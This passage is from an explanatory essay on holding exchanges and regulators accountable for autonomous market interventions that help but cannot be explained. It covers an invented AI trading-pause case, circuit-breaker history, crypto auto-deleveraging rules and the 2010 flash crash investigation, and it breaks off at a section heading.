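# Accountability for autonomous market interventions that help but cannot be explained

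## What it means for a market intervention to help and yet be unexplained

A market intervention changes how a financial market trades or what its members can borrow, in order to steady the market rather than to make a trading profit. Exchanges, regulators and central banks sometimes intervene by halting trading in a share, changing how long orders wait, or lending to institutions that have run short of cash. An intervention is autonomous when a system carries it out without a person approving the individual act. It is illegible when nobody can accurately state the reasons for it, even with full access to the system. An intervention that is both autonomous and illegible may still do good, in which case the body responsible can show that it helped but can't explain why the system made it.

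In an invented case, shares in a mid-sized engineering company start to fall at 10:41 on a Tuesday, with no news about the company or its industry. In under two minutes the price drops about 8 percent, from $20.02 to $18.40. An AI system that the exchange runs, with authority to pause trading in any share, then pauses trading in this one for 90 seconds. When trading resumes the price climbs, and ten minutes later it stands at $19.80. The exchange's logs show every input the system received, the version of the model that was running and its output, an instruction to pause. The exchange's staff and the company that developed the model each rerun it on the same inputs and get the same instruction. Neither can explain what triggered it, or why the system had not paused trading during a similar fall in another share the week before. Most shareholders are pleased. A pension fund that sold at $18.45,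 seconds before the pause, is unhappy, as is a trading firm whose order to buy at $18.30 was never filled, and both ask the exchange why the system paused trading when it did.

### How a price can fall without news

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the orders waiting to be filled. Buyers post bids and sellers post offers, each with a price and a number of shares. The midpoint is halfway between the best (highest) bid and the best (lowest) offer, and traders commonly treat it as the current price. Suppose the engineering company's book holds bids for 500 shares at $20.00, 800 at $19.98 and 1,000 at $19.90, and the lowest offer is at $20.04. The midpoint is then $20.02.

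Someone now sells 2,000 shares at once. The sale fills the two highest bids and 700 shares of the third, at an average price just under $19.96. The best offer is still $20.04, but the best bid is now $19.90, so the midpoint has fallen to $19.97. Nobody has learned anything about the company, and the seller may have just needed cash. Liquidity is the ease of trading a large amount without moving the price. With ten times as many shares at each bid, the same sale would not have moved the midpoint.

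Bids are also easy to withdraw. Many come from market makers, firms that quote prices to buy and sell all day and earn the difference. When a price drops fast, a market maker cannot tell whether the seller knows something, so it is often safer to cancel its bids and wait. Each cancellation leaves fewer bids, so the next sale pushes the price down further. The drop also triggers some investors' standing instructions to sell below a certain price, which adds to the selling. A fall like this can reverse as soon as buyers return, and a pause gives them time to look for news and see that there is none.

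False news can move prices just as quickly. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch market regulator AFM, describes how an X account with just over 1,100 followers posted in April 2025 that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, went from a 4.7 percent loss to a 3.4 percent gain, and then lost the gain. The regulator blames trading models that reacted to the rumour together. An automatic trading pause at that moment would have stopped a rise, and its designers would have had to decide in advance whether a rise on a false rumour counts as disorder.

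### Four conditions that pass for one another

People call an intervention "unexplained" in quite different situations, and what would put the matter right differs from one to the next.

A public rule can explain an intervention even when people dispute the rule itself. For example, US exchanges have a published rule that halts all share trading when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. The rule explains why trading halted, but it doesn't show that 7 percent is a good threshold.

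Sometimes the decision-maker knows the reasons for an intervention but withholds them, as when a central bank secretly lends to a failing bank. An inquiry with the power to open the files can uncover those reasons.

Sometimes the market event itself is unexplained. For example, researchers still disagree about what caused the flash crash of May 2010, when US markets fell and recovered very quickly. Better data or analysis might settle the question.

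Sometimes the decision is illegible, like the pause at 10:41. The closest real parallel is a Nasdaq order type in which an AI model sets how long an order waits. Disclosure does little to explain such a decision. The exchange in the invented case could publish every number in its model, and the trading firm would be no closer to an answer.

The conditions overlap, which is why people confuse them. In the invented case, the cause of the fall is unresolved and the decision to pause is illegible. Suppose investigators later found that one large sale by an insurer in need of cash had started the fall. They would know why the price dropped, but not whether the system had reacted to that sale, to the cancelled bids that followed, or to some pattern in another share. A fall that nobody can explain may also trigger a legible halt, because a rule that halts trading after a 7 percent drop applies whatever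 the cause. Secrecy adds a further complication, because an authority can withhold its reasons without revealing whether it has any.

### Explaining a system and explaining a decision

A global explanation is an account of how a system behaves in general. A local explanation is an account of why it made one particular decision. In a simple system the two come together. Imagine a pause rule that computes a score:

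score = 2 × (percentage fall in the midpoint) + 3 × (cents by which the gap between best bid and best offer has widened)

The rule pauses trading in the share when the score passes 20. The formula is the global explanation. If the midpoint has fallen 7 percent and the gap has widened by 3 cents, the score is 14 + 9 = 23. The local explanation follows from this arithmetic. The fall contributed 14 and the widening 9, and neither alone would have triggered the pause.

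A large neural network also reaches its output by arithmetic, and the exchange can print out the whole calculation for 10:41. But the calculation uses millions of learned numbers, most of which match nothing a trader would recognise. The developer can still study the system from outside, for example by feeding in thousands of past falls. It might find that the system pauses trading in nine out of ten falls of more than 6 percent when bids are scarce and there is no news. This global explanation may be accurate, but it does not show why this share got a pause and last week's did not. The developer might also look for small changes to the inputs that would have reversed the decision, such as removing one cancelled order. This sometimes uncovers the reason, but in a complex model hundreds of small changes may each reverse the decision. An engineer who then picks the one that sounds most sensible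 is supplying the reason themselves.

Trading firms already face this problem on a smaller scale. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, acknowledges that firms may not always be able to trace a model's outputs back to particular inputs. In one case study, a tool reads a firm's notes on a client and recommends a worse price. If the client objects, the firm may be unable to explain why the price changed, and so may struggle to show that it treats similar clients alike. The Board advises firms to monitor outputs and to set hard limits on price, order size and total risk outside the AI layer, where the model cannot alter them.

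### Which parts of accountability survive

Holding someone accountable for a decision requires five things: a named person or body that must answer for it, a record of what happened, the reasons for the decision, a separate judge, and a consequence if the judge is not satisfied.

The easiest part of accountability to keep is having someone named to answer for the system, because the naming happens before anything goes wrong. FMSB wants every market-facing AI agent to have one owner for its code and another for its use and risk. The AFM, anticipating agents that create other agents, proposes that each agent able to place or cancel orders should have a person or company as its "sponsor-of-record", and that any sub-agent should inherit its parent's regulatory status. Both bodies have trading firms in mind, but an exchange could name an executive for its pause system in the same way. Naming an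 executive means little if they have no way to control the system, and a person watching a 90-second pause has only those 90 seconds to end it early.

An unexplained intervention also leaves a record, which can be better than that of a human committee, whose members forget and whose minutes leave things out. The record depends on the exchange having stored the inputs and the exact model version, and on the inputs being sound. The AFM points out that a firm will find it harder to reconstruct why a model gave a particular output if someone has tampered with its input data.

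The exchange's managers can explain why they installed the system, how they set its numerical goal, how they tested it and what limits they fixed. The pension fund can therefore learn why the exchange lets a machine pause trading in shares, but not why the machine did not act until the price reached $18.40. An explanation of the policy may be enough for shareholders as a group, but it does not answer the fund's narrower complaint about the timing of this pause.

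When an intervention is unexplained, a court or regulator can still check that the system stayed within its limits and that the exchange tested it properly. But it cannot look for mismatches between the stated reasons and the record, which is how reviewers often discover that an official relied on something improper. If the pause at 10:41 depended in some way on which member firm was losing money, the exchange's answer would not reveal it, and a reviewer would have to look for a pattern over many pauses.

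A regulator can impose most consequences, such as ordering compensation or having the system switched off, without knowing why the system acted. Repairing the system is harder, because engineers who do not know what caused a bad trading pause can retrain the model and test it again but cannot be sure they have removed the cause.

### "It helped" is a claim about something that did not happen

If reasons are missing, results have to carry more of the weight. In the invented case the result looks plain enough: the price was $18.40 at the pause and $19.80 ten minutes after trading resumed. But that compares the market before the pause with the market after it. The benefit of the pause is a different quantity:

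benefit = outcome with the pause − outcome without the pause

The second term is the counterfactual, what the market would have done without the intervention, and nobody observed it. Buyers might have returned at $18.30 within twenty seconds, in which case the pause delayed the recovery, or the price might have fallen to $15.

Comparing prices before and after a pause is especially misleading here, because the system acts only after a steep fall, and steep falls without news often reverse on their own. Suppose that 80 of every 100 such falls reverse within ten minutes without intervention, and that 85 do so after a pause. Over 100 pauses, the exchange could point to 85 recoveries. If the two groups of falls were otherwise alike, the pauses would account for about five of those recoveries. Nobody could tell from a single recovery whether it was one of the five.

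FMSB is reassured that a firm can judge outputs afterwards even when it cannot explain them, and gives price forecasts as its example. Forecasts suit this argument well because a firm can compare a forecast of $20 at noon with the actual price at noon. It cannot check a trading pause in the same way, because the pause changes the price it would be checked against.

The intervention did not help everyone. The trading firm that failed to buy at $18.30 lost a bargain, while whoever would have sold to it avoided a loss. An exchange that counts only the recovery has already decided whose interests matter. It has also chosen a time span that leaves out later effects, since traders who come to expect pauses may behave differently the next time a price slides.

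None of this requires anyone to know why the system paused. An exchange could compare many falls in which the system paused trading with similar falls in which it did not, and find a real benefit even if nobody could explain the individual decisions. An intervention can therefore help and be unexplained, though an exchange needs many interventions to show the benefit.

### How far autonomous AI had got by late 2026

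The newest official figures come from the United Kingdom, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of these firms, 105 answered the detailed questions on AI agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80 percent of those 105 firms had deployed agents, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9 percent used agents for tasks such as executing trades or expected to within a year.

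The 2 percent figure understates the kind of autonomy that matters for the 90-second pause. In the same survey, 46 percent of firms had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, which does not require a person to approve each one. Ordinary trading software has worked that way for years. When FMSB writes that market-facing AI is not fully autonomous, it means that people supervise the system and can step in, not that they approve every order.

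Large firms such as JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on its own whether to buy or sell, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. The same article reports that in the UK survey, only 24 percent of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Some of that ignorance has more to do with secrecy than with systems that cannot be explained, since a supplier may know things that its customers do not.

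Market professionals do not expect a sudden change. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, traders told St. Clair (2026) that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) likewise expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents serving as supervised assistants and tightly limited execution tools.

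Regulators are further behind in adopting AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators. National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds* reports that 40 percent of the 130 regulators were still exploring AI and 2 percent had reached the most advanced stage. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, so the share at the most advanced stage may have grown since.

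Authorities use AI mostly for monitoring and analysis. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 4 December 2026) reports that agencies use it to monitor exposures and communication. The Bank for International Settlements lists four uses among central banks and supervisors: official statistics, economic analysis for monetary policy, oversight of payment systems, and supervision. The list does not include market intervention. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) explains that central bankers have a particular reason for caution, because rare shocks are central to their work and AI tools often misread unusual situations. One participant in an OMFIF survey, quoted in finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*, said, "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people."

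As of December 2026 there is no publicly known case of an exchange, regulator or central bank using an illegible system to intervene in a crisis. A secret one could exist, since central banks have hidden emergency lending before, but it would be far ahead of anything that authorities describe in surveys. Official worry in 2026 has centred on private trading agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined in November how these agents might amplify volatility. In June, Breeden's *Agents of change* (2026) left open whether markets need an automatic stop for faulty AI models. The Cambridge researchers argue that regulators must themselves adopt AI able to act without human oversight, to keep up with the systems they supervise, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos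 raises oversight concerns* (2026).

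## Circuit breakers: public rules whose benefit is still disputed

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits trading when prices move by a set amount. Nearly forty years after US exchanges adopted the first one, researchers still disagree about whether such halts help.

### How US exchanges arrived at 7, 13 and 20 percent

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6 percent. Parts of the market stopped working that month because buyers and systems could not cope. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that a bad enough crash will interrupt trading whether or not anyone plans for it, so it was "far better to design and implement coherent, coordinated circuit breaker mechanisms in advance".

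The exchanges recount what followed in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which they wrote with advisers from firms such as BlackRock and Citadel Securities. In 1988 they agreed to halt trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400, which were then falls of about 12 and 19 percent. As share prices rose, the same point drop became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but when the Dow dropped 350 points on 27 October that year, it had lost only 4.54 percent. Trading stopped for half an hour, the Dow fell another 200 points after the reopening, and the market closed early.

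Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, thought this halt unnecessary. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little evidence that buyers had run out. In 1998 the exchanges moved to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent. On 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent, short of the lowest threshold, and rebounded within minutes. A separate five-second pause did stop trading in one futures contract. The exchanges afterwards lowered the thresholds.

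The present rule dates from 2012 and compares the S&P 500 with its previous close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. halts all US share trading for 15 minutes, and each of these two halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market until the next day. The MWCB Working Group concedes that nobody can set such levels with "surgical precision", and says the industry in effect compromised between thresholds that had proved too low in 1997 and too high in 2010.

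### Price bands for a single share

Pauses in a single share are far more common than market-wide halts. A scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down governs these pauses. The SEC approved it in May 2012, on the same day as the new market-wide thresholds, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. The scheme sets a band around a reference price, normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The reference price changes only when a newer average differs from it by at least 1 percent.

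According to Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, the band extends 5 percent either side of the reference price for shares in the largest companies and for heavily traded funds, and 10 percent for most other shares. In 2015 both widths doubled near the opening and the close, but the exchanges ended the doubling for some shares in 2020.

Take the engineering company whose shares fell from $20.02 to $18.40, and suppose that it is large enough for the narrower band and that its reference price is $20.00:

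lower band = $20.00 × (1 − 0.05) = $19.00

upper band = $20.00 × (1 + 0.05) = $21.00

Nobody may trade the share below $19.00. If the lowest offer falls to $19.00 and the highest bid is below that, a 15-second clock starts. Trading continues if buyers take the shares offered at $19.00, or the sellers cancel, within that time. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes and reopens with an auction. If the five-minute average drops to $19.78 as the price falls, 1.1 percent below the old reference price, the lower band moves to $18.79.

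For a smaller company the lower band would start at $18.00, so a fall to $18.40 would not trigger a pause. The pension fund in the invented case could have worked this out before it sold.

It is less clear whether the pauses help. Moise and Flaherty (2017), two SEC economists, found in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that prices tended to return to their earlier bands after a pause, which is consistent with a brief shortage of buyers. But most of the 15-second episodes reversed before any pause began, so some of the longer falls would probably have reversed without one too. The scheme was also meant to prevent obvious pricing errors, but the economists found no drop in cancelled trades, their proxy for such errors, compared with the simpler single-share breaker that the bands replaced.

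### 24 August 2015: 1,278 halts in a day

The bands had their hardest test on the morning of Monday, August 24, 2015, when the Dow lost almost 1,100 points in six minutes and regained nearly 600 in the next eight, according to *The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015*. The S&P 500 never fell as much as 7 percent, so there was no market-wide halt, but trading in individual securities was halted 1,278 times. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Most such products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares should track the value of what the fund holds.

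The New York Stock Exchange's rules for delaying an opening in a disorderly market seem to have helped set off the circuit breakers. Because of those rules, nearly half the securities that the funds held did not start trading when the exchange opened. Without those prices, the funds were hard to value. The delays cannot be the whole explanation, since a fund tracking Nasdaq shares also swung wildly although all Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

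Gerig and Murphy looked for the causes of the pauses in a sample of 926 funds, of which 231 paused. They sorted the funds into quarters on each of several measures and compared the top and bottom quarters. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were 7 times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds whose order books had thinned most were 5 times as likely to pause as those whose books had thinned least. The best predictor was how closely a fund normally moved with the S&P 500, where the ratio was 21 to 1. That measure still predicted pauses after they controlled for volume and liquidity, and they suspected that it stood in for causes they had not measured. The rule explains exactly why each fund paused that morning, but the price swings that triggered the pauses are only partly explained.

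Because the rule was readable, its critics could find a flaw in it. When a share opened without a trade, its first reference price was the midpoint between the bid and the offer. Suppose a share closed at $20.00, and the next morning there is a stray bid of $15.00 and an offer of $20.20. The midpoint is $17.60, and even a doubled band of 10 percent reaches only $19.36, so an ordinary trade at $20.00 would fall outside it. The exchanges showed the SEC that these midpoints were often skewed and that most pauses occurred in securities that had not traded at or near the opening. The SEC approved a change to the calculation in April 2016 (Federal Register, 2016).

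### The magnet effect

Traders who know what price drop will trigger a halt can rush to sell before it happens and so help to bring it about. This is called the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6 percent and a fund must raise cash today. Selling now costs it an extra 0.5 percent because there are few buyers. The fund estimates that if it waits, there is a 20 percent chance that a halt will leave it unable to sell until prices are 5 percent lower, an expected cost of 0.2 × 5 = 1 percent. So it sells now, which pushes the market closer to the threshold and gives traders who are still waiting more reason to hurry.

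*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, presents a model in which the prospect of a halt leads traders to trade earlier, which can make prices more volatile. It also considers traders who can move to a second market when the main one stops. This happened in July 2026, when Korean chip shares crashed and contracts tracking the chipmaker SK Hynix kept trading on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, during Seoul's halts. Armani (2026), in *What Korea's chip crash showed about Hyperliquid's equity markets*, puts the volume at $21.8 billion for the month.

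In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing compared a model market with a circuit breaker to an otherwise identical one without. The breaker generally lowered share prices, MIT Sloan reports. Investors in the model cannot adjust their holdings once trading stops, so they want less risk as the market nears the threshold, and prices swing more. The model provides a counterfactual that real markets never do, but only for investors who behave as it assumes.

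The best-known real case is from China, where exchanges began in January 2016 to halt trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5 percent, and to close for the day when it moved 7 percent. The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the regulator suspended the rule after it had been in force for four trading days. Later that year, a subcommittee advising the SEC cited evidence that selling had intensified as Chinese markets neared the 7 percent threshold, and proposed raising the first US threshold to 10 percent.

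The Chinese thresholds were close to the falls of about 4.5 and 7 percent that stopped US trading in October 1997. After that episode, too, people in the industry suspected that the triggers had added to the selling because they were so close together and the second closed the market for the day. Neither case proves that the triggers had this effect. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, and they fell further later in January, when the rule was no longer in force. Still, the two episodes suggest that any magnet effect depends on the gap between thresholds and on how long a halt locks traders in.

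### March 2020: four halts in ten days

The market first hit the current US thresholds at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The percentages below are falls in the S&P 500 from the previous close.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

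The halts operated properly, with more than 9,000 securities promptly stopping trading each time and every S&P 500 share reopening within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The MWCB Working Group also found that the volatility of quoted prices soon fell to about the level of other days that spring. It concluded that the halts "appear to have had the intended effect" of calming the market.

The group saw no magnet effect either. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 percent and turned back before reaching 7. On 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13 percent threshold without reaching it. On all four halt days it fell well past 7 percent after trading resumed, which suggested to the group that sellers were not trying to reach that threshold. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), based on detailed records of trades and quotes, reached a similar conclusion. Traders held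 back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and afterwards selling pressure eased and prices became more informative.

This is decent but limited evidence against a strong magnet effect at 7 percent. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, which left hardly any time for a rush to sell. On those three mornings, stock index futures had already fallen to their own 5 percent limit overnight. Only the 18 March halt followed a long decline during normal trading. Both studies also come from the exchanges or their industry body, which have an interest in finding that their rule works.

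The evidence that the halts calmed the market is even weaker, because nobody knows how those four days would have gone without them. Better evidence will accumulate slowly, because the S&P 500 fell 7 percent within a day only 16 times between 1962 and the group's report in 2021, including the four days in the table.

### Closing the winners' positions: 10 October 2025

While a halt only delays trading, a rule on crypto exchanges called automatic deleveraging closes some traders' positions. It applies to perpetual futures, contracts without an expiry date that let people bet far more than their own money on a coin's price. When the price moves too fast, a losing trader's collateral may run out before the exchange can close the bet. The exchange then draws on an insurance fund and, if that is not enough, forcibly closes bets on the winning side.

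Most exchanges use a formula to choose whose bets to close. BitMEX, a crypto exchange, was using it by 2016. The formula multiplies a trader's percentage profit by their leverage, which is the size of the bet divided by the trader's own money at stake. The exchange closes the bets with the highest scores first. Exchanges that use the formula handle well over 95 percent of trading in these contracts, according to *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025).

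Suppose traders A and B have each put up $100 to bet on a fall. A's bet is $1,000 and B's is $400, so their leverage is 10 and 4. Both are 20 percent in profit, which gives them scores of 2.0 and 0.8. The exchange needs to close $700 of bets, and could divide that amount in several ways:

| Rule | Closed for A | Closed for B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | $700 | $0 |
| Bring both down to equal leverage (3.5) | $650 | $50 |
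| Same percentage from each | $500 | $200 |

All three rules fit in a sentence and close the same amount. They differ in who bears the cost.

On 10 October 2025 crypto prices crashed, insurance funds ran out, and several exchanges used automatic deleveraging to stay solvent. On Hyperliquid the episode lasted about 12 minutes and involved $2.1 billion of liquidated positions. Hyperliquid publishes enough data for outsiders to reconstruct what happened to each account. Binance uses the same formula but publishes less data, so outsiders cannot check its individual decisions.

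*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hyperliquid data to test whether the exchange took more from winning traders than it needed. For each failed bet, it compares the price at which the trader's collateral ran out with the price the market would have paid. The difference, multiplied by the size of the bet, is the shortfall that winning traders had to cover. By this measure, Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million too much of their profit. The range comes from valuing the closed positions at different moments shortly after the event. In a replay of the event under alternative rules, the best rule cut the excess to about $3 million. But the replay holds the path of prices fixed, so it leaves out how traders would have reacted to a different rule.

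In December 2025 Chitra, who runs the crypto risk firm Gauntlet, put the excess at $650 million, according to Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*. The February 2026 version of Chitra's paper gives roughly that figure for the size of the positions closed and puts the lost profits at less than a tenth of it. The first widely reported estimate was therefore more than ten times too high, even though the formula and the data were public.

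Whether the traders lost anything is also disputed. Campbell, Hey and colleagues point out in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) that closing a bet at a fair market price takes no money from its owner. They cite an analysis by Jia and colleagues which found that Hyperliquid had closed bets on a fall near the bottom of the market, a good time to get out. Results varied between traders, though, because the closures came in waves. A trader who held the bet as protection against losses elsewhere would also have lost that protection during the crash.

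Campbell and colleagues judge a rule by how much risk it leaves the exchange with. By that measure, the best rule reduces the most leveraged bets first until leverage is equal. Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules*, show that the rule that leaves the least risk also treats accounts less equally than taking the same percentage from each. They replayed the day across 18 Hyperliquid markets and found a range of compromises that were both fairer and less risky than what the exchange did. The three research teams agree that Hyperliquid could have done better, but disagree on what a rule should achieve.

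They could have this argument because the formula was public. Traders could estimate their place in the queue before the crash, and critics could recalculate the outcome afterwards. In March 2022, by contrast, the London Metal Exchange responded to a crisis in the nickel market by suspending trading and cancelling trades that members had already made. Campbell and colleagues call that intervention opaque and note the legal challenges that followed. A readable rule lets people predict an intervention and contest it on specific grounds, but it doesn't show that the intervention helped. The evidence on whether deleveraging helps is as unsettled as the evidence on trading halts.

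### Thresholds that a machine learns

No exchange is known to let a machine-learning system set its halt thresholds, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to examine such a halt. The closest simulations still use fixed thresholds. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a simulated market of AI trading agents with an automatic stop. With 400 agents running on a DeepSeek model, the stop triggered an average of 0.6 times per calm hour when set at three standard deviations, a measure of how unusual a price move is, and 0.2 times when set at five. The higher setting gives fewer false alarms but less protection. Agents that stopped trading after a 3 percent loss did not deepen the fall, but when they sold at that threshold instead, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 price shocks.

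One of the deleveraging rules that Chitra and colleagues tested learns by adjusting itself after each round of closures. If it takes $6 million from winners in a round where $4 million would have been enough, it takes a smaller share of the next shortfall. Anyone with the figures for each round can retrace these adjustments, so a rule can learn and still be understood. Hyperliquid's formula scored $64.86 million on a combined measure of taking too much and spreading the burden unevenly, while the learning rule scored $4.41 million. Taking the same percentage from every winner did slightly better, at $3.40 million.

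A neural network that chose a new halt threshold every minute would be harder to follow. Traders could not calculate where trading would stop. This might weaken the magnet effect, because they would have no fixed threshold to sell ahead of, or it might make them sell earlier for fear that a halt could come at any price. Either way, the pension fund could no longer work out the answer for itself.

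## The flash crash of 2010 and what its investigators could explain

The closest historical match to the pause at 10:41 is a five-second stop in futures trading on 6 May 2010, which a system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange imposed without human approval. The price stopped falling, and within half an hour the market had regained most of its losses. Unlike the invented exchange, the Chicago exchange could state exactly why its system acted. But nobody has shown that the pause caused the recovery, and researchers still disagree about what caused the fall.

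### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The standard account of the crash is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's main sequence of events at length. Share prices had been falling all day on bad news about European government debt. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 and lets investors protect themselves against a fall in the whole market without selling their shares. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. By 2:30 p.m. the bids in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

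At 2:32 p.m. a fund company, which news reports identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 1,800 in the next, and if volume then rose to 50,000, it would aim for 4,500. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, with human traders doing part of the work.

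High-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold large positions, bought many of the first contracts. By 2:41 they held a net total of about 3,300 contracts and had started to sell. Volume rose as they traded contracts with one another, which made the algorithm sell faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holding grew by only about 200. By then the remaining bids were worth $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

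CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, reported that the E-mini reached its low at 2:45:28 and that sales of just 1,100 contracts in the half-second before had taken the price down 12.75 points, or about 1.2 percent. The last 6 of those points took five milliseconds. The exchange's system then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Trading resumed with bids at 1,056.50 and offers at 1,056.75, and the price then rose more than 40 points.

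Many individual shares were still falling. Trading firms had set their systems to stop after extreme price moves, and staff wanted to check their data before restarting the systems. Few real bids were left, so some sales went through at placeholder quotes that market makers had never expected anyone to use. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded at one cent. By 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most shares were trading at normal prices again.

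### Did the five-second pause cause the recovery?

The safeguard that stopped trading is called Stop Logic. It pauses order matching for five seconds if filling a chain of stop orders (standing instructions to sell once the price falls below a set level) would move the E-mini by more than 6 points. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the reopening price. The pause on 6 May was autonomous, but anyone with the rule and the order book could work out why it came when it did.

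CME Group credits the five-second pause with letting traders supply badly needed liquidity, "ultimately leading to the market rally". The joint report is more careful about cause. It says that selling pressure eased during the pause, buying interest grew, and prices steadied when trading resumed. But it cites the episode as a sign that a pause can give people time to reassess and algorithms time to reset.

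The low price may have attracted buyers without the pause in trading, though the timing is striking. Kirilenko and colleagues describe a model by Huang and Wang in which market makers keep only a limited capacity to take on risk, because being ready to trade at every moment is expensive. When a very large sale arrives, they buy only after the price has dropped far enough to compensate them for the risk. On that view, buyers would have come back at around 1,056 even without the pause. The run of stop orders may also have been nearly over.

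The recovery began before the big seller had finished. Its algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 afterwards, mostly into a rising market. So the change must have come from the buyers, or from other sellers holding back. The pause probably helped by interrupting the stop orders at a time when the order book was almost empty, but a single case is not enough to determine how much it helped.

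### Why the investigation took nearly five months

The two staffs published preliminary findings on 18 May, twelve days after the crash, and their final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The 151-page preliminary report found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, Compliance Week reported, and set out six working hypotheses and findings to pursue. One was that the fall in index products had spread to individual shares. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that about 250 firms traded the E-mini between 2 and 3 p.m., and that investigators looked especially closely at those with the ten largest positions on each side.

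Futures trading was easier to reconstruct than share trading. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, which gives the CFTC a record of every trade with the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second, and codes for the buyer's and seller's accounts. Share trading was spread over many exchanges and private venues that kept separate records. Brokers answered requests for customer data through electronic blue sheets, which in 2010 did not give the time of each trade. A separate audit trail recorded the times of orders, but it did not yet cover shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

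Joining these records was hard because a firm might appear under one code in Chicago and another in New York. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls the work of that period a "cumbersome, complex, and time-consuming process that was prone to error". Two clocks that disagreed by one second could also reverse the apparent order of many events, because high-frequency traders were exchanging almost 2,000 E-mini contracts a second at the height of the crash.

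Besides examining records, the staffs interviewed trading firms and learned why so many had stopped trading. Some had hit internal loss limits, some doubted their price data, and some feared that the exchanges would later cancel their trades. The firms could give these reasons because people had set the limits and decided when to switch the systems back on.

The final report described two linked shortages of buyers, the first in the E-mini and the second in individual shares. The large automated sale set off the first shortage in a nervous market with few bids. Firms that trade on price gaps between markets then spread the selling pressure to shares by buying the cheap futures and selling shares or index funds against them. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, took the report to mean that there was "no one culprit".

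### The futures exchange's objection

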